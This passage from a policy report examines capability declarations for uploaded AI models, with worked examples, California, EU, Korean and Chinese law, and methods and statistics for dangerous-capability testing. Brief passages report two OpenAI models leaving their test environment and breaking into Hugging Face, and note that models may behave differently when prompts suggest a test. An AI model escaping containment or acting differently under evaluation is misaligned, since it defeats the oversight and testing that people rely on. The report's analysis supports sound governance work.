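If a model meets several conditions, the platform takes every action listed for them. Compute includes the compute used to train any base model, and "unknown" counts as "yes". Treating "unknown" this way would be harsh on someone who fine-tunes a model without knowing how much compute the original developer used, so the platform should copy this figure from the base model's declaration where one exists.

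The 10^25 figure comes from the EU's presumption, and the lower compute threshold comes from McKernon and colleagues. Moderator review follows Civitai's earlier practice for models tagged as depicting real people. A regulator would still have to choose the score thresholds and decide who must run which tests.

The platform or authority must be able to hold a model before release. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a position paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, points out that disclosing safeguards is effective only if release depends on having them. But without a deadline, a hold could become a ban simply because no one made a decision, so the platform or authority would need a time limit.

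After publication, the developer would have to keep the declaration current. McKernon and colleagues propose grouping related models into families. A new version would need a complete entry if it exceeded the family's most capable version by, for example, 20% in size, compute, training data or a relevant test result. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name. Developers would also confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

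Under the 20% rule, developers should compare each version with the last complete entry. If they compared it only with the previous version, two successive increases of 15% would not trigger the rule, even though together they come to about 32%. Some changes warrant a new declaration whatever the percentage. The Partnership on AI gives the example of adding video to a text-only model, and Anthropic's proposal includes a new system card whenever a company adds a substantial new capability.

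### Three invented uploads

The table applies the rule to three imaginary models. Both text models have results below every test threshold.

| Entry | Image adapter | Small text model | Large open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Small adapter for a public image model | 7 billion, all active | 1.2 trillion, 60 billion active |
| Training data | 40 photographs of one person | 15 trillion tokens of general text | 35 trillion tokens of general text |
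| Compute, including any base model | About 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP |
| High-risk speciality | No | No | No |
| Trained to depict a real person | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Hold for a moderator | Publish | High-impact, restrict access |

For the image adapter, the decision to publish depends on the answer about a real person. If the form had only a free-text field for training data, the uploader could truthfully write "40 high-quality portraits", and the software would publish the adapter. If the form asked about "identifiable" people, an uploader might think that it meant only celebrities. It would be clearer to ask whether the images show a real person, famous or not, and whether that person agreed. A moderator could then approve an artist's self-portrait adapter and reject one made from a former partner's holiday photographs.

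The Partnership on AI's capability types would put this adapter and the small text model in the same middle type, which also includes GPT-4. The adapter belongs there because it makes realistic images, and the text model because it is a general-purpose generator.

The small text model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, so its classification depends on whether it has a high-risk speciality. Suppose the developer finished training with 20 billion tokens of exploit code. That is only 0.13% of the training data, so the developer could truthfully say that the model was not trained "primarily" on cyberattack data. If the form had a separate field for each stage of training, the entry for the last stage would reveal the speciality, and the model would be classified as high-impact. A required cyberattack test might also reveal it, but only if the test was good enough.

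Vague wording can also put the small model in too high a class. One of the Partnership on AI's signs of a frontier model is that its provider lets it run commands or take actions in the real world through a released application. Developers are supposed to consider the frontier category if any one sign applies. If the small model came with a tool for running code, a cautious developer could label it a frontier model.

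The large model is high-impact because of its compute. If the developer truthfully wrote "more than 20 trillion tokens", software that read this as 20 trillion would calculate 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a figure below the threshold. Requiring the developer to give an exact number or tick a compute band would prevent this error. Software also cannot compare "competitive performance" on a cyberattack test with a danger threshold, so it should return the form to the developer. If the actual score reached the threshold, the platform would also have to hold the model and refer it to the authority.

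Comparing models with the frontier creates another problem for this approach. The Partnership on AI asks whether a model is significantly more advanced than the current state of the art, and a developer whose open-weight model is a few months behind the best closed one can truthfully answer no. That answer could matter a great deal, because Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) says the Partnership on AI recommended against open release of the most capable models.

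### Fixed fields or free text

Fixed fields allow software to compare millions of uploads, but they cannot suit every model. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative models on open platforms. One developer of storytelling models had left standard benchmarks out of the card because there was no good benchmark for storytelling. "You don't need math QA benchmarks for story writing", the developer said. If the form required a mathematics score, the card would contain a precise number with little bearing on how well the model writes stories.

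Free text has the opposite weakness, because developers can fill in the field without giving a platform anything to act on. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card to avoid liability. Developers may also become vaguer when signing exposes them to blame. The storytelling developer worried about who would be liable for misuse and preferred a broad licence that disclaimed responsibility.

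Fixed fields should probably determine a model's class, with free text to explain them. Developers could use the free text to describe their test methods, report an unexpected ability or say why they marked a field "not applicable". An explanation could raise the model's class or prompt a human review, but it should never lower the class automatically, because a well-written paragraph could then override a bad test result.

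### Who sees the answers

McKernon and colleagues would keep almost the whole registry confidential. The public could only look up whether a developer had registered a particular model. They worry that test results could show malicious people how to obtain hazardous abilities, and that technical details could help competitors. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* raises a similar problem with public model cards, since information that helps responsible users find well-protected models also helps offenders find unprotected ones.

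The NTIA, however, wants test results to be public to the extent possible, and McCaslin and colleagues argue that public transparency about dangerous-capability tests is crucial for trust. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from noticing when a declared score looks too low.

Different fields of the declaration could go to different recipients. The public card would contain the base model, size, compute band, assigned class, tested domains and test dates. The authority would receive the dangerous-capability scores, the prompts that worked and the full methods. The platform would only need to know whether a result had reached the threshold, and the authority could send it a signed yes or no. Small platforms would then not have to store a searchable list of the models most useful to criminals.

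Confidentiality protects less once the weights are public, because anyone with enough skill and hardware can run their own tests. It is most useful before publication, while the authority can still stop the release, and for methods that outsiders would struggle to work out.

### The burden on hobbyists

Even a short form would take a lot of time in total on a large platform. Declarations for all 2.96 million public models on Hugging Face would take about 493,000 hours at ten minutes each, or 5.9 million hours at two hours each.

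Many developers also lack the skills to answer the harder questions. A member of an academic group told Tang and colleagues that people who build models are not necessarily trained to evaluate their risks and "don't really know where to start". At one company, an ethics team ran the safety tests and helped write that part of the card. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (2024) warns that broad evaluations may add costs for small communities, which may also fear that strict risk disclosures will drive users away.

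Chae and colleagues are less worried, because model cards are written for technically capable readers rather than ordinary consumers. But they accept that too many items can overwhelm people, and suggest stricter disclosure for more capable models. Their own template has nine numbered parts and dozens of boxes, which is a lot to fill in for someone who spent a weekend fine-tuning a chatbot.

Software can fill in the parameter count from the files and copy details from the base model's declaration. *TechOps* (2025), a set of documentation templates for the AI Act, similarly has the documents for a fine-tuned model refer back to those of its parent. The developer would add only what had changed, and complete the longer form only if a trigger question or compute figure required it.

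Using a language model to write the declaration is riskier. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found that generating cards without the models' research papers caused a noticeable loss of information, more than leaving out the configuration files did. Hobbyists rarely publish a paper about an upload, so a language model would have little to work from. It could draft a description from the files, but it could not supply results for tests that nobody had run.

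The few trigger questions would have to remain compulsory even for the smallest uploads. An exemption based on size or compute would allow someone to upload the image adapter without being asked whose photographs it was trained on.

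## What the law already requires of developers and hosting platforms

No law in force in California, the EU, South Korea or China requires developers to make a general declaration of a model's capabilities before uploading it, or requires platforms to collect developers' test results before publishing the weights. Some developers must already test their models, document the results or notify a government, and some hosting platforms must act once they know that something they host is unlawful.

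| Law | Developer's main duty | Hosting platform's duty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a report on each frontier model | None |
| California AI Transparency Act | Put hidden markers in generated images, video and audio | From 1 January 2027, not knowingly offer systems that lack the markers |
| EU AI Act | Keep documentation; notify the Commission of models with systemic risk | No duty to check uploaded models |
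| EU Digital Services Act | None specific to models | Act on illegal content it knows about |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Decide whether an AI product is high-impact | None specific to uploads |
| China's generative AI rules | For public services that could influence opinion, assess security and file the algorithms | None for model repositories; app stores must ask about AI features |

### California's duties on developers

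SB 53 comes closest to requiring a public account of capabilities, but only for frontier models. According to the California Assembly analysis of the bill, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report for each model it releases, and the largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The bill set no standards for either document, so two developers' reports on similar models may not be comparable. The enacted law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

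The California AI Transparency Act applies to far more developers, but it concerns the origin of content. Since 2 August 2026, developers of image, video and audio generators have had to embed a "latent disclosure" in their systems' output, which is hidden, software-readable data giving the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) quotes State Senator Josh Becker, a co-author of the Act, calling it a "nutrition list".

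The Act originally covered only developers whose systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, removed that condition. The change took effect immediately, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), defines a "covered provider" as anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A student who publishes a fine-tuned image generator on Hugging Face therefore appears to have the same duties as a large company.

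Covered providers must also offer a free tool for checking whether a file came from their system. SB 1000 lets them refer people to someone else's compatible tool, so hobbyists don't have to run their own. But users must be able to reach the tool through the system's interface, and a model uploaded only as weights has no interface. A link in the model card may be enough, though the Act does not settle this.

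The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) presents Becker's case for SB 1000. Becker argues that people increasingly struggle to tell machine-made content from human work, which helps those who spread disinformation, harass people or commit fraud. The original Act also did not require markers to follow common standards. Large social media platforms only have to read markers that do, so their users might never see the others. The committee's analysis gives a further reason to cover small developers: open-source models have made it cheaper and easier to create fake nude images of real people, and a threshold of a million users would miss many of these models.

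### California's ban on hosting unmarked systems

From 1 January 2027, under a 2025 amendment, a hosting platform "shall not knowingly make available" a generative system that does not make the disclosures the Act requires (AGORA, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, 2025). A hosting platform is any website or application from which Californians can download a generative system's source code or weights, whether or not they pay. The definition has no minimum size, so it covers a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

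SB 1000 left this ban unchanged but greatly widened its effect. Under the old threshold, a platform could argue that a small developer owed no disclosures, so hosting its unmarked image generator was lawful. A stricter reading would have banned platforms from hosting any unmarked generator, whoever made it. Now that almost every developer of a publicly accessible generator owes disclosures, both readings lead to nearly the same result.

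Text generators probably fall outside the ban because the Act requires no markers in text, so the ban does not address text models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Image adapters are harder to classify. An adapter cannot produce an image without its base model, so a platform could argue that the adapter alone is not a generative system.

The Act does not define "knowingly". The word should at least protect a platform that does not know what a particular upload does. A platform that has run the model, or received a complaint with convincing evidence, would have trouble claiming ignorance. It is less clear whether the word protects a platform that deliberately avoids looking. California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowledge of the relevant facts, and does not require knowing that the conduct is unlawful. That definition applies to crimes, but if a court took a similar approach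 here, misunderstanding the Act would not excuse a platform.

SB 1000 expressly exempts covered providers from monitoring licensees of their systems. The ban that applies to hosts has no equivalent sentence. A platform could argue that the word "knowingly" makes one unnecessary, but the state could reply that legislators knew how to rule out a monitoring duty and did not do so for hosts.

The marking requirement is also hard to apply to open-weight models. Developers must mark content only to the extent technically feasible, but the marker must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Developers often add markers with separate software after the model has produced an image, and anyone who has the files can delete that step. Even a marker trained into the weights may not survive further training. If a durable marker is not feasible for open weights, their developers may have few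 obligations, and the ban on hosts would have little effect. If courts decide that it is feasible, platforms may have to remove many open-weight image generators.

A violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, and if they win, the violator must also pay their reasonable legal fees. For covered providers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer who leaves an unmarked generator online for 30 days could owe $150,000. The daily rule also covers large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders but does not mention hosting platforms, so a court would have to decide how to count a host's violations. If it counted one per model, a platform hosting 1,000 unmarked generators would owe $5 million.

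Lawyers for a hosting platform will probably prefer a blanket rule to judging each upload. The platform could accept weights only with a signed attestation that the system places the required disclosures, block Californian users, or stop hosting image generators. An attestation would resemble a capability declaration and would be easier to check, since the platform can run the generator and look for a marker. But an uploader who ticked "no" would give the platform the knowledge that makes hosting unlawful, so the platform would have to reject the upload. Uploaders would therefore have a strong reason to tick "yes", even if that was false.

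### A penalty for claiming the wrong exemption

The Act severely punishes one kind of false self-classification. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, warned that the marking rules would treat the words of people who speak through AI voice tools as synthetic, and could reveal their disabilities. It suggested exempting audio-based assistive technology. According to the Assembly committee's June analysis, Becker worried that bad actors would exploit an outright exemption, and proposed that the marker instead identify the system as assistive.

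As enacted, the Act does not apply to systems designed to function primarily as assistive technology until 1 January 2029. A covered provider who falsely claims that a system qualifies faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, ten times the ordinary amount. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a false claim lasting 30 days could cost $1.5 million.

Capability declarations could follow this model, in which developers classify themselves but face a much larger penalty for a false answer that would exempt them than for an ordinary breach. In California's version, however, the section containing the $50,000 penalty expires on 1 January 2029, while the ban on false claims remains. The ordinary $5,000 penalty expressly excludes violations of that ban, so the ban will then have no penalty of its own. From the same date, markers must state whether a system is assistive, and a false marker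 could still violate that separate requirement.

### The dispute over open-source licences

The coalition of GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected to a different part of SB 1000. A June draft required covered providers to cancel a licence within 72 hours of learning that an identifiable licensee had modified a system so that it no longer complied. GitHub argued that this conflicted with open-source licences, which are perpetual and irrevocable so that developers can safely build on each other's work. The coalition preferred the approach in an EU code of practice, which lets open-source developers meet their responsibilities by describing good practice in their documentation.

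In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, the free-software advocate Kühn (2026) rejected this argument. Permissive licences such as MIT let a redistributor add further terms. The GPL, which requires people to share modified versions on the same terms, already ends for anyone who violates it. Kühn also argued that the dispute was moot because the widely used generative systems were not free software. That description fits commercial chatbots better than the models on Hugging Face, many of which people can download under standard open-source licences.

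WITNESS (2026), a civil-society organisation that helps people preserve audiovisual evidence, also wanted to keep the cancellation rule. Once a licensee removes the markers from a system, the original provider's compliance no longer protects anyone. WITNESS saw cancellation as the only way to stop such a licensee from continuing indefinitely.

The legislature adopted a compromise after this exchange. A provider who learns of a violation can now either cancel the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to make the system compliant or stop using and distributing it, and must report which it has done. If the licensee does neither or fails to report, the provider must tell the Attorney General. Providers therefore no longer have to revoke an irrevocable licence, but licensees still don't have the freedom the licence grants, because the statute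 forbids them to keep using or distributing a non-compliant system.

The provider must also inform each licensee of the Act's duties when granting the licence. For open weights, the model card would be a convenient place to do this. The provider can take the later steps only if it knows about the modification and can identify the licensee, which will often be impossible when an anonymous account publishes the altered copy.

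### How developers classify their own models in the EU

The EU's procedure is closer to a capability declaration, but the developer notifies the European Commission, not a hosting platform. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the condition is met.

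The two weeks can begin before training ends, because developers plan their compute in advance. If a company commits in March to a training run that will pass the compute threshold in August, it knows in March that the presumption will apply, so it must notify the Commission months before it has finished weights to test or upload. A developer whose model stays below the threshold has no such early signal. It would have to test the model and compare it with the most advanced ones, and the Act sets no score at which the duty begins.

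The developer can contest the classification in the same notification. It must show that, although the model meets the condition, its specific characteristics mean that it exceptionally does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains in the class. If the Commission designates a model by its own decision, the developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

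The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. A hosting platform could check new uploads against it, but the list is only useful for models the Commission already knows about, and a simple check would not identify a copy uploaded under another name.

### Documentation and the open-source exemption

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results. Of the documents EU law requires, this is the closest in content to a capability declaration. The provider must give it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and to national authorities, but does not have to publish it or give it to a hosting platform.

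The provider must give a second set of documents to companies that build the model into their own products, so that they can understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, which is the only one of these documents that has to be public.

The open-source exemption removes the need for the technical file and the documents for other companies, but developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. The training data can stay private, so a developer may qualify even if outsiders could not reproduce the model.

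A developer who charges for a model can lose the exemption. Under the Act's preamble, publishing a model in an open repository does not by itself count as making money from it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also deny the exemption to models licensed only for research or non-commercial use. An academic who adds a "research only" condition as a precaution may therefore have more paperwork than one who releases a model without restricting its use.

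Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the open-source exemption. Their developers must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. This makes sense for models already classified as having systemic risk, but it creates a problem for identifying those trained with little compute. An open-source developer below the compute threshold does not have to document test results for the AI Office unless the model has high-impact capabilities, but may need to run those tests to find out whether it does.

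### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), it gained the power on that date to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines.

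*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 of the AI Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. A developer who gives the AI Office a false test result in such an answer therefore faces a legal risk that someone who enters the same result in a voluntary model card may not.

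Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) calls a recall the Act's most severe measure in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, but a recall can do little about weights that people have already copied.

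The Commission also depends on others to tell it about problems. It has reportedly opened channels for public complaints, for companies that build on other developers' models and for whistleblowers. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post.

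### What EU law expects a host to know

The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law for online intermediaries, determines when a platform is responsible for what its users upload. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content it stores for a user as long as it has no actual knowledge of the content. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or block access to it. In claims for damages, a host can also lose its protection if it knows of facts that make the illegality apparent.

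Anyone can send a host a notice about illegal content. The notice establishes actual knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Notices work reasonably well for a model openly advertised as able to undress people in photographs, since the EU now bans such systems. They work poorly when a complaint alleges that a developer understated a model's capabilities, such as a chatbot's ability to help with cyberattacks. The host might need weeks of testing to check this, and the understatement may not be illegal.

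Article 8 of the Digital Services Act rules out any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or actively look for illegal activity, so a regulator could not use the Act to make Hugging Face test every upload. Requiring a self-assessment form is easier to reconcile with this rule, because the platform only collects and compares answers.

The Act has a similar procedure for online marketplaces. Before a trader can sell to consumers, Article 30 requires the marketplace to collect the trader's name, contact details and a self-certification that the trader will offer only lawful products or services. The marketplace must then make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable and complete, for instance by searching free official databases. Small marketplaces are exempt. These rules would usually not cover a site where people share free models, but the procedure could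 be adapted to capability declarations.

Declarations would also give platforms information on which they may have to act, such as an uploader's admission that a model can generate sexual images of real people. Under Article 7, hosts do not lose their legal protection just because they investigate voluntarily and in good faith, but they still cannot ignore what they find. A cautious platform might therefore prefer not to ask for declarations unless the law required every platform to do so.

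### A US bill that would accept model cards

In March 2026, US Representative Don Beyer introduced a bill that would give the model card a role in federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) went to a committee and imposes no duties unless Congress passes it. If it does, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, would have a year to write the detailed rules, which would apply 90 days later.

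The bill would require developers to publish information about training data, computing power, intended purposes and known risks. They would also have to report how the model performed on public or industry-standard benchmarks, either in their own tests or in an audit. The bill lists twelve areas for these results, including biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, elections, medical questions and hiring. Developers could comply by including this information in a model card or system card.

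This would be much closer in content to a capability declaration than California's markers are. The rules would also require a machine-readable version for a central government website, so that software could compare models. A developer who built on another covered model would have to link to that model's disclosures and report any significant changes. The Federal Trade Commission could penalise violations in the same way as unfair or deceptive business practices.

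The bill would create no duty for hosting platforms, and it exempts any "fully open-source" model without defining the term. A broad definition would exempt much of Hugging Face, but the bill would still cover the many open-weight models whose developers withhold their training code and data if the term were defined strictly.

Coverage under the bill can depend on reach or compute, but also on whether a model performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk, or whether someone could easily modify it to do so. A model can therefore be covered even if safeguards conceal its ability. Developers would have to judge how easily others could modify a model before any regulator has defined "easily". The Federal Trade Commission would have to tell a developer that the law covers it at least 14 days before taking enforcement action, which would protect developers who had misjudged their coverage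 in good faith.

### Self-classification in South Korea and filing in China

Under Article 33 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, a business that offers AI must itself check in advance whether the AI is high-impact. It can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the result. If the AI is high-impact, the business must manage risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records of the safety measures.

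South Korea's confirmation procedure helps a conscientious company that cannot tell whether its hiring software meets the legal definition. It does less to identify companies that prefer not to know, because requests are voluntary. It also works better for finished products than for uploaded weights, because the definition depends on the field of use, which an uploader often cannot know.

China requires more before a service reaches the public. Its 2023 rules cover all generative AI services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. In 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document on how to conduct the assessment, which providers could do themselves or commission from someone else. A national standard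 replaced the document in November 2025.

The 2024 document shows how specific a compulsory self-assessment can be. A provider had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test, and the model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those drawn. In a separate test, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. These tests measure whether a service avoids prohibited content, so the results would not give a platform a capability profile.

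Research groups that do not offer a service to the public are exempt from the 2023 rules, and publishing weights for others to run may not count as offering one. Anyone who builds a public chatbot from those weights would have to complete the assessment if the chatbot could influence public opinion.

China does, however, require a declaration at upload for apps. Under labelling rules in force since September 2025, an app store must ask developers whether their app generates content with AI before making it available. Only developers who answer yes must supply materials on how the app labels that content, and the store must check them. The rule does not cover capabilities or repositories of model weights.

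## How developers test a model's capabilities before release

A developer filling in a capability declaration has to turn a broad question, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack, into a number that software can compare with a threshold. The developer must choose what to test, how hard to try to get the model's best performance, and how to score its answers. Two careful developers could choose differently and report different scores for the same model.

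### From a question to a score

Developers first choose which risks to test for. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) specifies four that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk should assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; people losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Within a domain, the developer needs to define an ability narrowly enough to test. "Cyberattack ability" is too vague, but "finding and exploiting a flaw in a web application without human help" would work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises testers to settle on this definition before running any tests.

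The developer then chooses tasks, usually from an existing benchmark. If the benchmark's questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, which would make its score too high.

Next, the developer runs the model with particular prompts, tools and limits on computation. The Network recommends small trial runs first, because set-up errors can change the result without anyone noticing. For example, a developer might test a heavily compressed copy of the model, or use a conversation format the model was not trained on. Either mistake could lower the score and lead an honest developer to declare less capability than the model has. Comparing the result with published scores can reveal such mistakes.

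Software can grade a multiple-choice answer or check whether a program works. For longer answers, developers often use another language model as the grader, and the Network advises checking a sample of its grades against human judgement.

Finally, the developer compares the score with the threshold and writes up the test. The write-up should give the model version, the settings, the number of questions and the uncertainty in the score, and the developer should keep full logs. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability without the elicitation settings "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

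### Benchmarks, dangerous-capability tests and human trials

General benchmarks, such as sets of science or coding problems, are quick to run and make models easy to compare. But they are weak evidence about any particular danger, since a model can do well on science questions in general but struggle with the steps an attacker would find hardest.

Dangerous-capability tests use tasks that more closely resemble the harm. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reports results on 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Another test, The Last Ones, simulates a long attack and counts how many of 32 steps the model completes. Cyberattacks suit this approach because a practice network can closely resemble a real one.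 Testers cannot safely let a model help someone build a biological weapon, so they use harmless procedures that need similar skills, or questions about laboratory work.

Neither type of test shows whether a person could use the model's help. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether this ability would help a beginner in a laboratory.

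In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet. Half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

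Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

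The trial also shows some problems that benchmarks miss. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for one task. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

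But a human trial can also understate what a model can do, because the result depends partly on the participants' skill with AI. People with more practice might have achieved more. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025, and METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

METR therefore proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check how well benchmarks predict real help, and using benchmarks for the models released in between. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a hosted chatbot, so it excludes open-weight models. For uploads, human trials are probably most useful for deciding where to set a benchmark threshold, since few developers could wait for a trial before each release.

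### Why a score is a lower bound

A correct answer usually shows that a model can do a task, unless the answer leaked into the training data or the model exploited a loophole in the test. But a model that fails may still succeed with different prompts, better tools or more computation, and anyone who downloads the weights can try these. A declared score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

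McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models' scores improve with extra computation. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, testers commonly allow a model about 1 million tokens per attempt. Raising the limit to 10 million improved scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points across six models, although the gain varied widely between models and the test used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million improved scores by 11.9 points.

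The gain was much smaller on other benchmarks. It was about 1 point or less on two software-engineering tests, where the usual limits were already high, and 0.3 points on a set of medical conversations. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this unusually high limit was too low to measure their full ability.

These figures depend on the rules of the experiment. Models could submit many answers, and a task counted as solved if any of them was correct. In some runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was right. These rules are realistic for an attacker who can see whether an exploit works, but less so for someone following laboratory instructions, who may discover a mistake only after weeks of work.

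Further training can raise a score again. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss further to estimate how capable a malicious user could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's paper on this work, concluded that releasing the model added little risk. But it acknowledged that OpenAI might have underestimated the model's maximum capability, for example because the training sets were small and lacked variety.

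According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice expects signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with methods that are at least state of the art and match what potential misusers could do, such as fine-tuning. Most people who upload models could not meet that standard.

A regulator could instead set the declaration threshold below the score it considers dangerous. If that score was 65% and later users were expected to add 12 points, the threshold would have to be about 53%. This would put more harmless models in the high-impact class, and the right margin would differ between tests. A declaration should at least give the token limit, so that readers can tell a brief test from a thorough one.

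Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test.

### How many questions a test needs

Even with perfect elicitation, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another, is:

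standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

Suppose a model scores 62% on 200 questions, and the threshold for the high-impact class is 65%:

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 55% to 69%. The threshold is inside that range, so the test cannot determine the model's class.

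To settle it, the developer needs an interval that extends less than 3 points either side:

number of questions = 0.62 × 0.38 × (1.96 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 1,006

This assumes that the model would score 62% again. In practice the new score would vary a little, and if the model's true rate was 62%, a 1,006-question test would give a clear result only about half the time. The developer would need about 2,050 questions for an 80% chance of a clear result. If a model scored 50%, 43 questions would be enough to put its interval below the threshold.

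Asking the same 200 questions repeatedly helps less than adding new ones. In an example where question difficulty varies evenly, Miller calculates that repetition can reduce the variance, the square of the standard error, by at most two thirds. Even with that reduction, the interval here would reach almost 66%. Related questions also provide less information than the same number of separate ones. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple estimate, and reducing it to that estimate would take about nine times as many questions.

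Good elicitation also leaves fewer questions for the final score. The Network advises testers to adjust their prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and calculate the final score on another, so that they do not tailor the set-up to the scored questions. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning as a starting point, although large benchmarks need a smaller share. With 200 questions, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final score. A score of 62% on 50 questions has a confidence interval of about 49% to 75%.

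The declaration form therefore needs a rule for unclear results. If the platform used only the score, the model in the example would avoid the high-impact class. If it required the whole interval to be below the threshold, a developer with 200 questions would need a score of 58% or less. The stricter rule gives developers near the threshold a reason to run a larger test, while the score-only rule lets them avoid the class through a lucky result. The intervals are easy to calculate with *evalci* (2026), a small software library that takes a table of results and runs on an ordinary computer.

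### Single tries and consistent success

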